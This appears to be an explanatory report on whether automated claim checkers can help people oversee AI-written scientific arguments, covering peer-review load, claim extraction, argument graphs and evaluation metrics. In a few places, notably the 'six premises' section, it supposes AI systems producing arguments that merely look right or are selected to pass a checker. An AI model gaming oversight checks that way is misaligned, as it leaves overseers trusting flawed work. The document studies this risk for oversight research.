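# Can automated claim verification help humans oversee AI-generated scientific arguments?

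## The oversight problem and what a claim checker would have to do

Automated claim verification uses software to find the claims in a text and decide whether evidence supports them. A claim is a true-or-false statement that the text presents as true. The software, or claim checker, can range from a single call to a language model to a team of AI agents with search engines and other tools. Interest in claim checkers has grown because AI systems now write scientific arguments faster than people can check them. The hope is that claim checkers will help people judge those arguments more accurately.

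Automated claim verification is one approach to scalable oversight, which some researchers call amplified oversight. This field seeks methods that let people judge AI work they could not reliably judge unaided, usually with help from other AI. People can oversee AI well on their own when they can recognise a right answer, as a teacher can when marking arithmetic, but they do badly when the answer is very long, outside their expertise, or one of thousands to check. To help them, one AI system may criticise another's answer, or two may argue opposite sides before a human judge. A claim checker instead breaks the answer into claims and tests them. These methods matter because developers also train AI systems on human judgements of their output. If people approve arguments that merely look right, training rewards AI systems for producing more of them.

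### Why AI-written science strains human review

Writing a plausible scientific paper used to take expertise and months of work. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, argues that this requirement served as a rough filter on unreliable work, and that AI has weakened the filter without making checking comparably easier. Ma adds that an author works out the structure of an argument once, while every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct that structure from the prose. NeurIPS's *AI for Science*, the description of a workshop on the same problem, adds that the truth about a scientific claim is often expensive to establish, slow to emerge or unavailable.

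Nobody has directly measured the burdens Ma describes, but conference submission counts give some idea of the load on reviewers. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) collects these counts for three large machine-learning conferences: the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS).

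| Conference | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 2,594 | 3,014 | 3,422 | 4,955 | 7,304 | 11,672 | 19,809 |
| ICML | 4,990 | 5,513 | 5,630 | 6,538 | 9,653 | 12,107 | 24,371 |
| NeurIPS | 9,467 | 9,122 | 10,411 | 12,345 | 15,671 | 21,575 | 29,703 (estimate) |
| Total | 17,051 | 17,649 | 19,463 | 23,838 | 32,628 | 45,354 | 73,883 (estimate) |

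The estimate for NeurIPS 2026 assumes that submissions grew at the same rate as the year before. Official counts can differ slightly. For example, ICLR (2026) reported 19,525 valid submissions in a retrospective on its review process, with 18,054 reviewers writing 76,139 reviews, or just over four each.

Hiemstra (2026), in a social-media post, put ICLR 2027 at 60,000 submissions, but the attached table lists 55,972. Either number is roughly three times the 2026 count, despite new limits of 20 papers per author and one paper for people who had never published at a major conference in the field.

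These counts include all papers, whether written by people or AI. Submissions were already rising before 2023, and Jayaram and colleagues do not firmly attribute the later growth to AI. They do cite an estimate that at least 17.5% of computer science abstracts posted to a large preprint server in 2024 showed signs of AI writing. The field has also attracted many new researchers. According to 机器之心's *ICLR 2027首轮评审，槽点有点多* (2026), a Chinese news report on the conference's reviews, the ICLR chairs said that newcomers far outnumber senior researchers, so qualified reviewers may not keep up even without AI making papers easier to produce.

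Some conferences have recruited more reviewers. The artificial intelligence conference AAAI received nearly 29,000 papers for 2026, about double the year before, and tripled its reviewing committee to 28,000 people, according to *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026). But *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (Turner, 2026) describes a journal that turned down a paper unread because it had nobody to review it.

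Reviewers have begun to use AI on their own initiative. ICML 2026 forbade some of its reviewers to use language models, and Dudík (2026) found in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that 22.5% of those who answered a later survey admitted using them anyway. Authors use AI too, sometimes with a conference's approval. In *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*, Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2026) offered ICLR authors AI feedback that reviewers would not see. A claim checker would therefore often replace informal AI help rather than a careful reading by an unaided expert.

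Besides the volume of material to review, individual checks can be slow. Jayaram and colleagues note that a line-by-line check of a dense proof can take a reviewer days. Ma distinguishes a paper's validity, meaning whether its evidence and reasoning support its claims, from its novelty and significance. A reviewer who knows the field can often form a first view of novelty and significance from the abstract and a figure. Assessing validity usually takes much longer, and claim checkers address this part of reviewing.

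### The stages of a claim checker

An argument that doctors once believed shows what the work involves:

- After a heart attack, people with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly.
- Certain drugs suppress these irregular heartbeats.
- So giving these drugs to people who have had a heart attack will save lives.

A checker begins with claim extraction, which means finding the claims in a text and restating each so that someone can check it on its own. For example, "Certain drugs suppress these irregular heartbeats" has to be restated to name the drugs, the kind of irregular heartbeat and the patients. A paper may also word a claim slightly differently in the abstract, the results and the conclusion, and the checker has to determine whether these versions mean the same thing.

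The checker then links the claims. This is part of argument mining, which automatically identifies the claims and premises in a text and which of them support or attack others. In the heart-drug argument, the statements about sudden death and about the drugs support the conclusion only together. Links also show which problems matter. Jiaxin Pei, a researcher quoted by 机器之心, complains that AI reviewers confuse a paper's limitations with its decisive flaws, since a language model can list a hundred limitations of even the best papers. Another researcher in the same report proposes asking whether fixing the problem would change the paper's main conclusion. A checker can apply that test only if it has identified which claims the conclusion depends on.

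The conclusion also depends on hidden assumptions, which are unstated premises needed to get from the stated premises to the conclusion. One possible example in the heart-drug argument is that suppressing the irregular heartbeats also removes the danger they signal. Authors leave out many assumptions because listing them all would be tedious, as Ma observes, so an omission is not a sign of bad faith or error. The checker has to find the assumptions that are both necessary and open to doubt.

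Next the checker looks for evidence in the paper itself, in other publications, or by running the paper's code. The evidence it needs depends on the claim. It can check the link with sudden death against records of patients followed after a heart attack, and suppression against heart recordings made with and without the drugs. To check the conclusion, it needs a comparison of deaths between patients who receive the drugs and similar patients who do not. Sometimes the evidence is unavailable. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of research, most of them built on language models. Code had been released for 83% of them, but the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run had been released for only 38%.

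The next step, claim verification in the strict sense, is to decide whether the evidence supports a claim, contradicts it or leaves it open. The resulting label, or verdict, is "supported", "contradicted" or "not settled". A checker could correctly mark both premises of the heart-drug argument as supported and its conclusion as not settled.

Finally, the checker shows its results to a person, and a poor display can make the earlier checks useless. A doctor who sees two green ticks beside the premises may take the conclusion as proven, but would probably ask for a trial if the display showed the doubtful assumption first.

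### Measuring how well a checker works

Suppose that a checker examines 1,000 claims, of which 50 are wrong, and flags the ones it judges to be errors.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound claims | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of real errors that the checker flags: 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of flags that are real errors: 40 of 135, or about 30%. The false-positive rate is the share of sound items that the checker wrongly flags: 95 of 950, or 10%. F1 combines precision and recall in a single number, their harmonic mean:

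F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The checker's F1 here is about 43%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low when either is low, so a checker cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything. Accuracy, the share of all claims classified correctly, is a poor guide when errors are rare. This checker's accuracy is 89.5%, while a useless checker that never flagged anything would reach 95%.

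Precision depends heavily on how common errors are. If 500 of the 1,000 claims were wrong, the same recall and false-positive rate would produce 400 correct flags and 50 false ones, and precision would rise from 30% to 89%. A benchmark in which half the items contain errors can therefore make a checker look much more reliable than it would be on ordinary papers. Even a false-positive rate of 10% per claim means about five false alarms in a sound paper with 50 claims.

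A claim checker can easily raise its recall by listing more possible problems, but a person then has more to review. Jayaram and colleagues imagine a model that lists 10 possible problems each time it reads a paper and has a 10% chance of including the critical error. If the readings are independent, ten of them raise the chance of catching that error from 10% to about 65%, but they leave a person with about 100 problems to sift through instead of 10.

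ICLR ran into false alarms in 2026 with a far narrower tool. ICLR reports that its chairs used software to catch references that AI had invented. The software extracted the references from each submission and looked them up in bibliographic databases and on the web. It also flagged some references to real papers, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title into English. At least three people examined each paper with flagged references before the chairs rejected any. This review could identify false alarms, but it couldn't measure how many invented references the software had missed.

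The same gap affects every claim checker. Experts can estimate precision by examining the flags, but to measure recall they need to know about the errors the checker missed. Some researchers therefore insert errors into sound papers, while others collect papers whose errors were later revealed by corrections and retractions. Inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, and the collected papers only provide errors that somebody managed to find.

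### Six premises

The case for claim checkers as a method of oversight rests on six premises.

1. They find the claims that matter. A checker that verifies every background fact and overlooks the main conclusion gives false comfort.
2. They recover how the claims support the conclusion, including what is unstated. Otherwise a reader learns that the parts are true without learning whether the argument holds.
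3. Their verdicts are right, for single and for composite claims. A composite claim has several parts, and it can be false even when each part is true on its own.
4. They find real errors in whole papers without too many false alarms. Success on isolated claims leaves this open, because a paper's error may lie in an appendix or in a conflict between two distant pages.
5. They stay reliable when arguments are selected to pass them. An author, human or AI, can write many versions and submit the one that draws no flags.
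6. People who use them decide better. Correct verdicts achieve nothing if readers ignore them, misread them or trust them too far.

Some uses need fewer premises. ICLR's software, for example, caught invented references without reconstructing any arguments. All six premises are needed when a person relies on the checker to judge whether an AI-written argument is sound as a whole.

Researchers can also test premise 6 directly, by giving the checker to some people but not others and comparing both groups' decisions with the right answers. If the checker clearly helped, weak evidence for premises 1 to 4 would be less worrying, though only for the kinds of people, texts and checker tested. The experiment would provide little evidence about premise 5, since authors have no reason to adapt to a checker until people rely on it.

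### Three meanings of "help"

Whether people "decide better" depends on what their decisions are compared with. In a hypothetical set of 100 arguments, the checker judges 85 correctly and 15 wrongly. The table gives the number of correct judgements in each group.

| | Checker right (85) | Checker wrong (15) | All (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 61 | 9 | 70 |
| Checker alone | 85 | 0 | 85 |
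| Person with checker | 77 | 3 | 80 |

The person scores 70 alone and 80 with the checker, but the checker alone scores 85, so the person's involvement lowers the result. Many studies would still report the gain from 70 to 80 as a success. Complementarity, in which a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone, would require a score above 85.

Of the 15 arguments that the checker gets wrong, the person judges nine correctly alone but only three with the checker. This is over-reliance, in which the person follows the checker when it is wrong and so does worse than without it. The overall gain hides this loss because the checker is usually right. For oversight, the loss may matter more than the gain, since the main reason to keep a person in the process is to catch the machines' mistakes. If AI-written arguments come to be selected for passing the checker, a growing share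 of the arguments the person sees will also be ones the checker gets wrong.

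## Extracting the claims from a scientific text

A claim checker extracts claims from a text before it looks at any evidence. It gives no verdict on a claim it misses, and if it words a claim badly, its verdict may not apply to the original text.

### What counts as a checkable claim

Researchers disagree about how broadly to define a claim. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) includes any statement that evidence could objectively show to be true or false. *Can AI Validate Science?* (Javaji, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gave its annotators a narrower definition, in which a claim is a specific, testable assertion about a paper's results, methods or contributions that also presents something new. Suppose a drug trial's introduction states as background that frequent irregular heartbeats raise the risk of sudden death. A checker using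 the narrow definition would skip that statement, even though it is a claim under the broad one. Skipping background saves work, but it can miss a false statement that the argument depends on.

Sentences make poor units for checking because some contain no claim, such as "We now turn to side effects", and others contain several. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) found 4.4 pieces of information per sentence in biographies written by ChatGPT. In 40% of the sentences, Wikipedia supported some pieces but not others, so no single verdict would have fitted the whole sentence.

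Papers also contain several kinds of statement that a checker has to treat differently.

| Kind of statement | Example | What a checker can test |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | "Patients on the drug had fewer irregular heartbeats than patients on placebo." | Whether the study's data show this |
| General claim | "The drug suppresses irregular heartbeats." | Whether this finding and other studies support it |
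| Hypothesis | "We hypothesised that the drug would prevent sudden death." | Nothing about the drug yet, because the authors have not said that the hypothesis is true |
| Recommendation | "Doctors should offer the drug after a heart attack." | The facts behind the advice, such as whether the drug prevents more deaths than it causes |

The wording of a statement may not be enough to tell what kind of statement it is. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a bullet point that reads "Investing in renewable energy sources", which could be advice or a report of what some company is doing. Only the line that introduces the list would show which.

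### From a sentence to atomic claims

Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's extraction method, begins with selection. A language model uses some of the surrounding text to judge whether each sentence contains anything verifiable. It then drops the sentence, keeps it whole or removes the unverifiable part.

Next, the model looks for ambiguity. "The 50 mg and 100 mg doses reduced pain and nausea" could mean that each dose reduced both symptoms, or that one dose reduced pain and the other nausea. If the context would lead most readers to the same interpretation, Claimify rewrites the sentence to make that interpretation explicit. Otherwise it drops the whole sentence, even if parts are clear.

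The model then splits what remains into atomic claims, which Min and colleagues define as short sentences that each convey one piece of information. This definition doesn't settle how far to split a sentence. Metropolitansky and Larson split "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" into one claim for each state, but note that one could also extract "California exists". *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter rule from the philosopher Bertrand Russell, under which an atomic claim gives one property of a thing or one relation between two things.

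Finally, each claim needs enough context to stand alone, and researchers call adding it decontextualization. In a scientific text, the missing context is often the population, the dose, the comparison or a hedge such as "may". Claimify uses brackets to mark words it inferred from the context, so that readers can distinguish them from what is explicit in the source sentence.

An invented sentence from the abstract of a drug trial shows the last two steps:

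"In 600 adults with frequent irregular heartbeats after a recent heart attack, 200 mg of the drug daily for six weeks suppressed the irregular heartbeats in 80%, against 20% on placebo, and was well tolerated, suggesting that it may reduce sudden death."

An extractor could turn it into four claims, with the restored context in italics:

1. The trial *of the drug* included 600 adults with frequent irregular heartbeats after a recent heart attack.
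2. *In adults with frequent irregular heartbeats after a recent heart attack*, 200 mg of the drug daily for six weeks suppressed the irregular heartbeats in 80%, against 20% on placebo.
3. *Adults with frequent irregular heartbeats after a recent heart attack* tolerated *200 mg of the drug daily for six weeks* well.
4. The drug may reduce sudden death *in adults with frequent irregular heartbeats after a recent heart attack*.

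The second claim contains two percentages, so a strict splitter would divide it again. But then neither half would contain the comparison between the drug and the placebo, which is the point of the trial. The word "suggesting" also indicates that the second claim is meant to support the fourth. The list leaves out this relation, so argument mining has to recover it.

Dropping a single condition can change what a claim means and which evidence bears on it.

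| What the extractor drops | What the claim becomes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Population | The drug suppresses irregular heartbeats in 80% of adults. | A trial in healthier adults appears to contradict the paper. |
| Dose | The drug suppresses irregular heartbeats in 80% of these patients. | A trial that found no effect at 20 mg appears to contradict the paper. |
| Comparison | Irregular heartbeats stopped in 80% of patients who took the drug. | A reader credits the drug with improvements that also happened on placebo. |
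| Hedge | The drug reduces sudden death. | A reader takes a suggestion for a result, or the checker accuses the authors of a claim they did not make. |

Metropolitansky and Larson measured how often missing context changes a claim's verdict. They took claims from four extraction methods and had a language model write a version of each with as much context as possible. They then searched for evidence on the original and expanded versions separately and compared the verdicts. Depending on the extraction method and search engine, the verdict changed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims. Some of these changes may have happened only because the two searches returned different pages.

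For another 7% to 10% of claims, both versions had support, but the evidence for the short version did not support the full one. For example, an extractor might shorten a sentence about Stephen Miller, the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies, to "Miller has been described as an architect". A search could then find a John Miller who designs buildings. The checker would correctly mark the claim as supported, but the evidence it cited would be about a different person.

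These tests used answers from Microsoft Copilot, a general chatbot, and gave the extractor the five sentences before each source sentence as context. In a scientific paper, the missing condition may be many pages away. Ma observes that authors may acknowledge a limitation in one paragraph without repeating it beside the claims it qualifies. An extractor given only the neighbouring sentences cannot add such a limitation to the claims.

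Language models also tend to drop conditions when they summarise science, a task close to extraction. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by 10 models with the original texts. Even when prompted for accuracy, most of the models stated results more broadly than the originals did, and three did so in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds that a summary contained a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high for the models as for human writers. Newer models may do better, and an extractor that works sentence by sentence has less need to compress, but the study is a reason to check that extracted claims keep their conditions.

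### How splitting affects the score

Checking a text one atomic claim at a time became popular with FActScore, which Min and colleagues developed to measure the accuracy of long AI answers. The score for one text is:

FActScore = atomic claims that a chosen source supports / all atomic claims in the text

A language model's overall score is the average over the texts it writes, ignoring questions it declines to answer. Human annotators checked biographies by three AI systems of the time against Wikipedia and gave them average scores of 42.5%, 58.3% and 71.5%.

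The formula rests on three assumptions: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they roughly fit these assumptions. Scientific arguments often don't fit them, because studies conflict and experts dispute what a result supports. Claims also differ in importance. One false claim about the main result can matter more than 30 correct background claims, but a paper with those 31 claims would still score 97%.

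The score also depends on how finely the extractor splits the text. Suppose only California had banned plastic bags. The sentence "California and New York have banned plastic bags" would score 50% if the extractor split it into one claim per state. If the extractor also extracted "At least one state has banned plastic bags" and "California exists", the score would rise to 75%, although the sentence would be no more accurate.

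Wanner and colleagues split the same AI-written biographies into claims using seven methods. The average number of claims per biography ranged from 20 to 44, and the average FActScore from 24.1% to 35.3%. The lowest score came from a method that used a grammatical parser and produced odd claims such as "Rights are civil". The other six methods scored between 33.0% and 35.3%. The methods that produced the fewest and the most claims both scored 33.0%, so two checkers can report the same score after testing very different lists of claims.

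Splitting claims into parts did not consistently help checkers reach the right verdict in two papers. *MiniCheck* (2024) found almost no change for GPT-4 and mixed results for smaller fact-checking models, at two to four times the cost. In *DecMetrics* (2025), splitting slightly reduced performance. Both papers counted a claim as supported only if the evidence supported every part, so each part gave the checker another chance to wrongly reject a true claim. If a checker recognises 95% of true atomic claims and its errors are independent, it will approve a true claim with four parts only 81% of the time (0.95⁴).

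Splitting can also distract a checker. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) broke numerical claims into yes/no questions and found that verification got worse, mainly because some questions concerned side issues and misdirected the model's reasoning. But an error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that when a statement with several parts was not split, the checker tended to approve it on evidence for only some of those parts.

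The results conflict partly because the evidence differed. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting claims raised F1 by about six percentage points on one dataset when each part came with its own evidence. When every part came with the same evidence for the whole claim, the gain almost disappeared, and on another dataset F1 fell by about seven points. The effect of splitting also depends on the checking model. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports that a way of splitting that helps one model may not help another, and *CREDENCE* (2026) cites gains of up to six points from training the splitter to suit a particular checker. Splitting is therefore most useful to an overseer when the checker finds separate evidence for each part. Even where splitting does not improve the overall verdict, it shows which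 part failed.

### How accurate extraction is on scientific texts

Extraction works well on short, carefully written passages. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Viana Diniz et al., 2026) introduces SciConBench, a benchmark that compares AI-written answers to medical questions with the conclusions of expert reviews. A language model first breaks both into atomic claims by splitting each sentence, adding context and rewriting claims that still lack a comparison or condition. It then removes claims that are redundant or irrelevant to the question.

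Two doctors checked 469 of the resulting claims, which came from 200 sentences. They judged that 96.4% of the claims were faithful to the source and that 96.0% contained the necessary context. For 98.0% of the sentences, the claims covered everything they should have, and for 90.5% they contained no redundancy. At this rate, a list of 50 claims would contain about two unfaithful ones. *VetScore* (2026), which describes a fact-checking method for answers about veterinary medicine, reports similar accuracy. In a manual check of 120 passages, 11 had problems, most of them minor, and none had missing claims.

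Claims are much easier to extract from these passages than from a full paper. The expert conclusions in SciConBench are a paragraph long, and the experts who wrote them have already decided what matters. In a full paper, an extractor has to find the important claims among hundreds of sentences about methods, earlier work and results.

*Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (Verma, Lüking and colleagues, 2026) narrows this search to sentences that mention a scientific entity, such as a task, dataset or method, and then identifies which of them make a contestable and verifiable assertion about that entity. It applies this approach to 50 papers about sentiment analysis, the automatic detection of opinions and feelings in text. Human annotators agreed well on which sentences contained claims, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80 (0 is chance agreement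 and 1 is perfect agreement).

A majority vote of three language models identified which of 294 human-labeled sentences contained claims, with an F1 of 0.864. A much smaller model trained on the three models' votes reached 0.877. These scores do not measure whether a system stated the claims correctly, which was harder even for people. Annotators' agreement fell to 0.46 when they recorded the relation a claim asserted, such as one method outperforming another.

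The scores also leave out the parts of an argument that name no such entity, a gap that Verma and colleagues acknowledge. For example, "These gains disappear on longer texts" could undermine a paper's main result without naming a task, dataset or method. Only 59% of the sentences in the body of the 50 papers mentioned an entity, and all 294 test sentences came from this group, so a claim without an entity could not count as a miss.

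The gap may be smaller for a paper's central claims. Verma and colleagues also used ClaimFlow, a collection of 1,365 central claims from 388 papers on language technology. About 92% of those claims mentioned an entity in their summary or supporting sentences. Without further training, the small model flagged at least one supporting sentence for 62.3% of the claims. Much of the shortfall arose because ClaimFlow and the study define a claim differently. When a person reviewed 50 supporting sentences that the model had not flagged, only 6% counted as claims under the study's rules. Most of the others announced a contribution ("we propose") or described a procedure.

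Javaji and colleagues' benchmark, CLAIM-BENCH, sets models the harder task of finding both the claims in a full paper and the evidence for them. Doctoral students marked claims and evidence in 100 recent papers on AI, avoiding heavily mathematical ones. Six language models then read the papers. The table gives each model's best results for claims and for evidence.

| Model | Claims: precision | Claims: recall | Claims: F1 | Evidence: precision | Evidence: recall | Evidence: F1 |
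|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| LLaMA-70B | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Gemini-Exp-1114 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.39 |

Even the best models missed about 40% of the claims the students had marked. Claude 3.5 and GPT-4-Turbo found a larger share of the evidence than of the claims, while the other four models found a smaller share. Most of the passages each model offered as evidence were not ones the students had chosen. Evidence is hard to find because it makes up less than 0.3% of the sentences and is often far from the claim.

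Asking the models about each claim separately helped them find more evidence, especially in long papers, but produced many doubtful links between claims and evidence. Claude 3.5 returned 174 claim-evidence pairs when it worked through the paper in three stages, and 639 when it searched for evidence for each claim in turn.

All six models are about two years old, so current ones would probably score higher. But people disagree about the right answers. When a second group of annotators marked 30 of the papers again, the F1 between the two sets of annotations was 0.755 for claims and 0.617 for the links between claims and evidence. A model that scored far above these levels might just have learned one group's habits. No better answer key is available yet. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) report in *PaperTrail* that they found no benchmark that lists every atomic claim in a set of scientific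 texts.

### Distorted claims and missed claims

An extractor can distort a claim or miss it, and avoiding one failure is only weak evidence of avoiding the other. Metropolitansky and Larson measured the two separately for four extraction methods, all using the language model GPT-4o. They checked whether each extracted claim followed from the source text. They also divided the source sentences into small pieces of information and counted how many of the verifiable pieces appeared in the extracted claims.

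| Method | Extracted claims that follow from the source | Verifiable information covered |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% |
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% |

VeriScore almost never distorted a claim but missed nearly half of the verifiable information. DnD missed the least, but about one in nine of its claims did not follow from the source.

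An overseer who sees only the list of claims might notice a distorted claim if its wording looks odd, and can compare any suspicious claim with the original passage. But a missed claim isn't on the list, so the overseer would have to read the whole text and check it against the list to notice the omission. That is much of the work the claim checker is supposed to save.

An extractor that misses claims can make a text look better. Suppose that a paper makes 20 claims, of which three are false. With a complete list and correct verdicts, the checker would report that 17 of the 20 claims, or 85%, have support. If the extractor missed five claims, including two of the false ones, the checker would report 14 of 15, or 93%. Every verdict on the list would still be correct, but the overseer would trust the paper more than they should.

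Extraction may also miss the claims that most need checking. In the study by Verma and colleagues, the small model found 89% of the claims in the results and later sections but only 62% of those in abstracts and conclusions, where authors state their main findings. Claimify is designed to drop sentences it cannot interpret with confidence. This avoids distorting their meaning, but a vague sentence may be the weak point of an argument.

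A checker can make omissions easier to spot by showing the full text, highlighting the passages that its list covers and giving a reason for each sentence it dropped. Claimify already attaches labels such as "Cannot be disambiguated" that could serve as reasons. Developers can also combine several extractors. The three language models in the study by Verma and colleagues made different mistakes, and only two of the 113 sentences with claims were missed by all three. A list of every sentence flagged by at least one model would therefore miss only those two, though it would also contain more sentences without claims.

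## Recovering how claims support a conclusion

Argument mining can show which claims a conclusion depends on by turning the text into an argument graph. A list of claims lacks this information, even if the list is complete.

### Argument graphs

In an argument graph, each node is a premise or a conclusion, and each arrow, called an edge, shows that one node supports or attacks another. A claim can be the conclusion of one step and a premise of the next. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) does not allow loops, because a premise is not an independent reason for a conclusion if it relies on that conclusion for support.

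The heart-drug argument has three nodes: the premises that frequent irregular heartbeats are associated with sudden death (A) and that certain drugs suppress these heartbeats (B), and the conclusion that the drugs will save lives (C). Because A and B support C only together, their edges meet at a junction and a single edge runs from there to C. Argumentation theorists call such premises linked, and they call premises convergent when each supports the conclusion separately. For example, if two trials had each found that the drugs save lives, either one would support C without the other.

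This difference affects how much a false premise weakens an argument. Suppose two premises each have a 90% chance of being true, independently. The chance that the conclusion has the support it needs is 81% if it needs both premises and 99% if either is enough. A graph that shows linked premises as convergent therefore makes an argument look better supported than it is.

An attack can target a node or the step between nodes. A trial in which more patients died on the drugs than on placebo would attack C. The suggestion that irregular heartbeats are only a sign of a damaged heart would attack the step from A and B to C without contradicting A or B. Theorists call an attack on a step an undercut. A checker that tests each node separately may miss undercuts because it doesn't test the steps between nodes.

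### How errors build up

Argument mining usually proceeds in stages. Segmentation marks where each component of an argument begins and ends in the text. Classification labels each component's type, such as claim, premise or evidence. The system then identifies which components are related and whether one supports or attacks the other.

Each stage uses the output of the one before, so errors compound. Suppose a system finds 80% of the components and, when it has found both ends of a link, recognises the link 70% of the time. If the errors are independent, it recovers about 45% of the links (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7). A chain that runs from the data through two intermediate claims to a conclusion has four components and three links, so the system would recover the whole chain about 14% of the time (0.8⁴ × 0.7³).

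Pirozelli and colleagues' results roughly fit this pattern. Their system, which uses GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 models, labelled relations in clinical trial abstracts with an F1 of 0.46 when the researchers supplied the components, but only 0.19 when it had to find them itself. It found components with an F1 of about 0.60, and 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.46 is about 0.17, close to the measured 0.19.

The scoring rule can exaggerate the loss, because a component counted as correct only if it matched the human annotation exactly. On student essays, the relation score fell from 0.23 to below 0.01, even though many of the system's components largely overlapped with the annotators'.

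### How far people agree

To score a system, researchers need texts in which people have marked the components and links. *An Argument-Annotated Corpus of Scientific Publications* (Lauscher, Glavaš and Ponzetto, 2018) adds these markings to the Dr. Inventor corpus, a collection of computer graphics papers. The annotators were a computational linguist and three scholars from the humanities and social sciences. *Transformer-based Argument Mining for Healthcare Applications* (Mayer, Cabrio and Villata, 2020) introduces AbstRCT, a collection of abstracts from randomised clinical trials.

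| | Dr. Inventor | AbstRCT |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | 40 full papers | 659 abstracts |
| Components | 12,289 | 4,198 |
| Components per text | 307 | 6 |
| Support links | 5,790 | 2,259 |
| Attack links | 696 | 342 |

Annotators agree less about links than about components. Three annotators independently marked 30 of the AbstRCT abstracts. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa (1 is perfect agreement), was 0.72 for finding components, 0.68 for telling claims from evidence and 0.62 for links. On the Dr. Inventor papers, agreement was 23% lower for links than for components. One reason is that annotators can agree on a link only if they agree on the components at both ends.

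Attack links are rare because authors mostly argue for their own claims, but they often carry the caveats a reader needs. In an example from Mayer and colleagues, an abstract reports that acupuncture led to 0.8 fewer hot flashes per day than a sham treatment, then adds that the difference was not statistically significant. A graph without this attack link would make the treatment look better than the abstract does.

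The Dr. Inventor graphs are also fragmented. The average paper's graph has 147 separate pieces of about two components each, and 94 of its roughly 205 claims have no support. Lauscher and colleagues suggest either that authors write very short chains of argument or that the annotators had trouble noticing links between distant passages. If the annotators missed such links, a system could score well on this corpus without recovering the path from a paper's data to its main conclusion.

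Full papers are hard for software too. *Multi-Task Attentive Residual Networks for Argument Mining* (2021) reports that over 1,000 components in the Dr. Inventor papers are split across non-adjacent passages. The number of possible links is an even bigger problem. A paper with 307 components has about 94,000 ordered pairs, and only about 160 of these are support or attack links. A system that linked 1% of the other pairs would add about 940 false links, or nearly six for every real one.

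In *From Argument Components to Graphs*, Baba and Chudziak (2026) reduce the number of component pairs to compare by considering only those within the same paragraph. This works for the student essays they studied, where most links are local, but in a scientific paper it would miss the link between a result and a conclusion ten pages later.

### How recent language models score

Language models can find and label argument components in trial abstracts very well if they have been trained on similar abstracts. Caputo, Greco and La Cava (2026), in *Argument Component Segmentation with Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned three small open models on annotated examples. On AbstRCT, the models reached an F1 of about 0.9 for segmentation and 0.92 to 0.96 for component type. Without fine-tuning, the same models scored 0.22 to 0.48 for segmentation.

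Good segmentation also stopped errors from spreading to the next stage. The type scores fell by less than 0.01 when the models worked from automatic segments instead of human ones. For an earlier system from 2022, the same change lowered the score by 0.23 on one part of AbstRCT. Caputo and colleagues did not test relations.

Identifying how claims relate to each other remains harder than identifying the claims themselves. The table gives F1 scores on AbstRCT from two papers that tested both tasks. The papers scored their systems differently, so the scores aren't directly comparable between rows.

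| System | Components | Relations |
|---|---|---|
| Mayer and colleagues | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Pirozelli and colleagues, components supplied | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Pirozelli and colleagues, components not supplied | 0.28 | 0.19 |

Pirozelli and colleagues' system scored 0.19 when it had to find the components itself, about half the 0.39 that the best earlier system in their comparison scored on the same task. They describe their 0.46 as an improvement on that 0.39, but their system was given the components for that score.

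Attacks are especially hard to recognise. Baba and Chudziak gave Gemini 2.5 models pairs of components from student essays and asked whether one supported the other, attacked it or did neither. In their best method, two copies of a model argued for different labels and a stronger model chose between them. This method had an F1 of 0.63 for support and 0.43 for attack, although the attack score is imprecise because the test included only 42 attacks. The debate helped when the researchers used it only for the 14% of pairs about which the first model was least certain. When they used it for every pair, it did worse than the stronger model alone.

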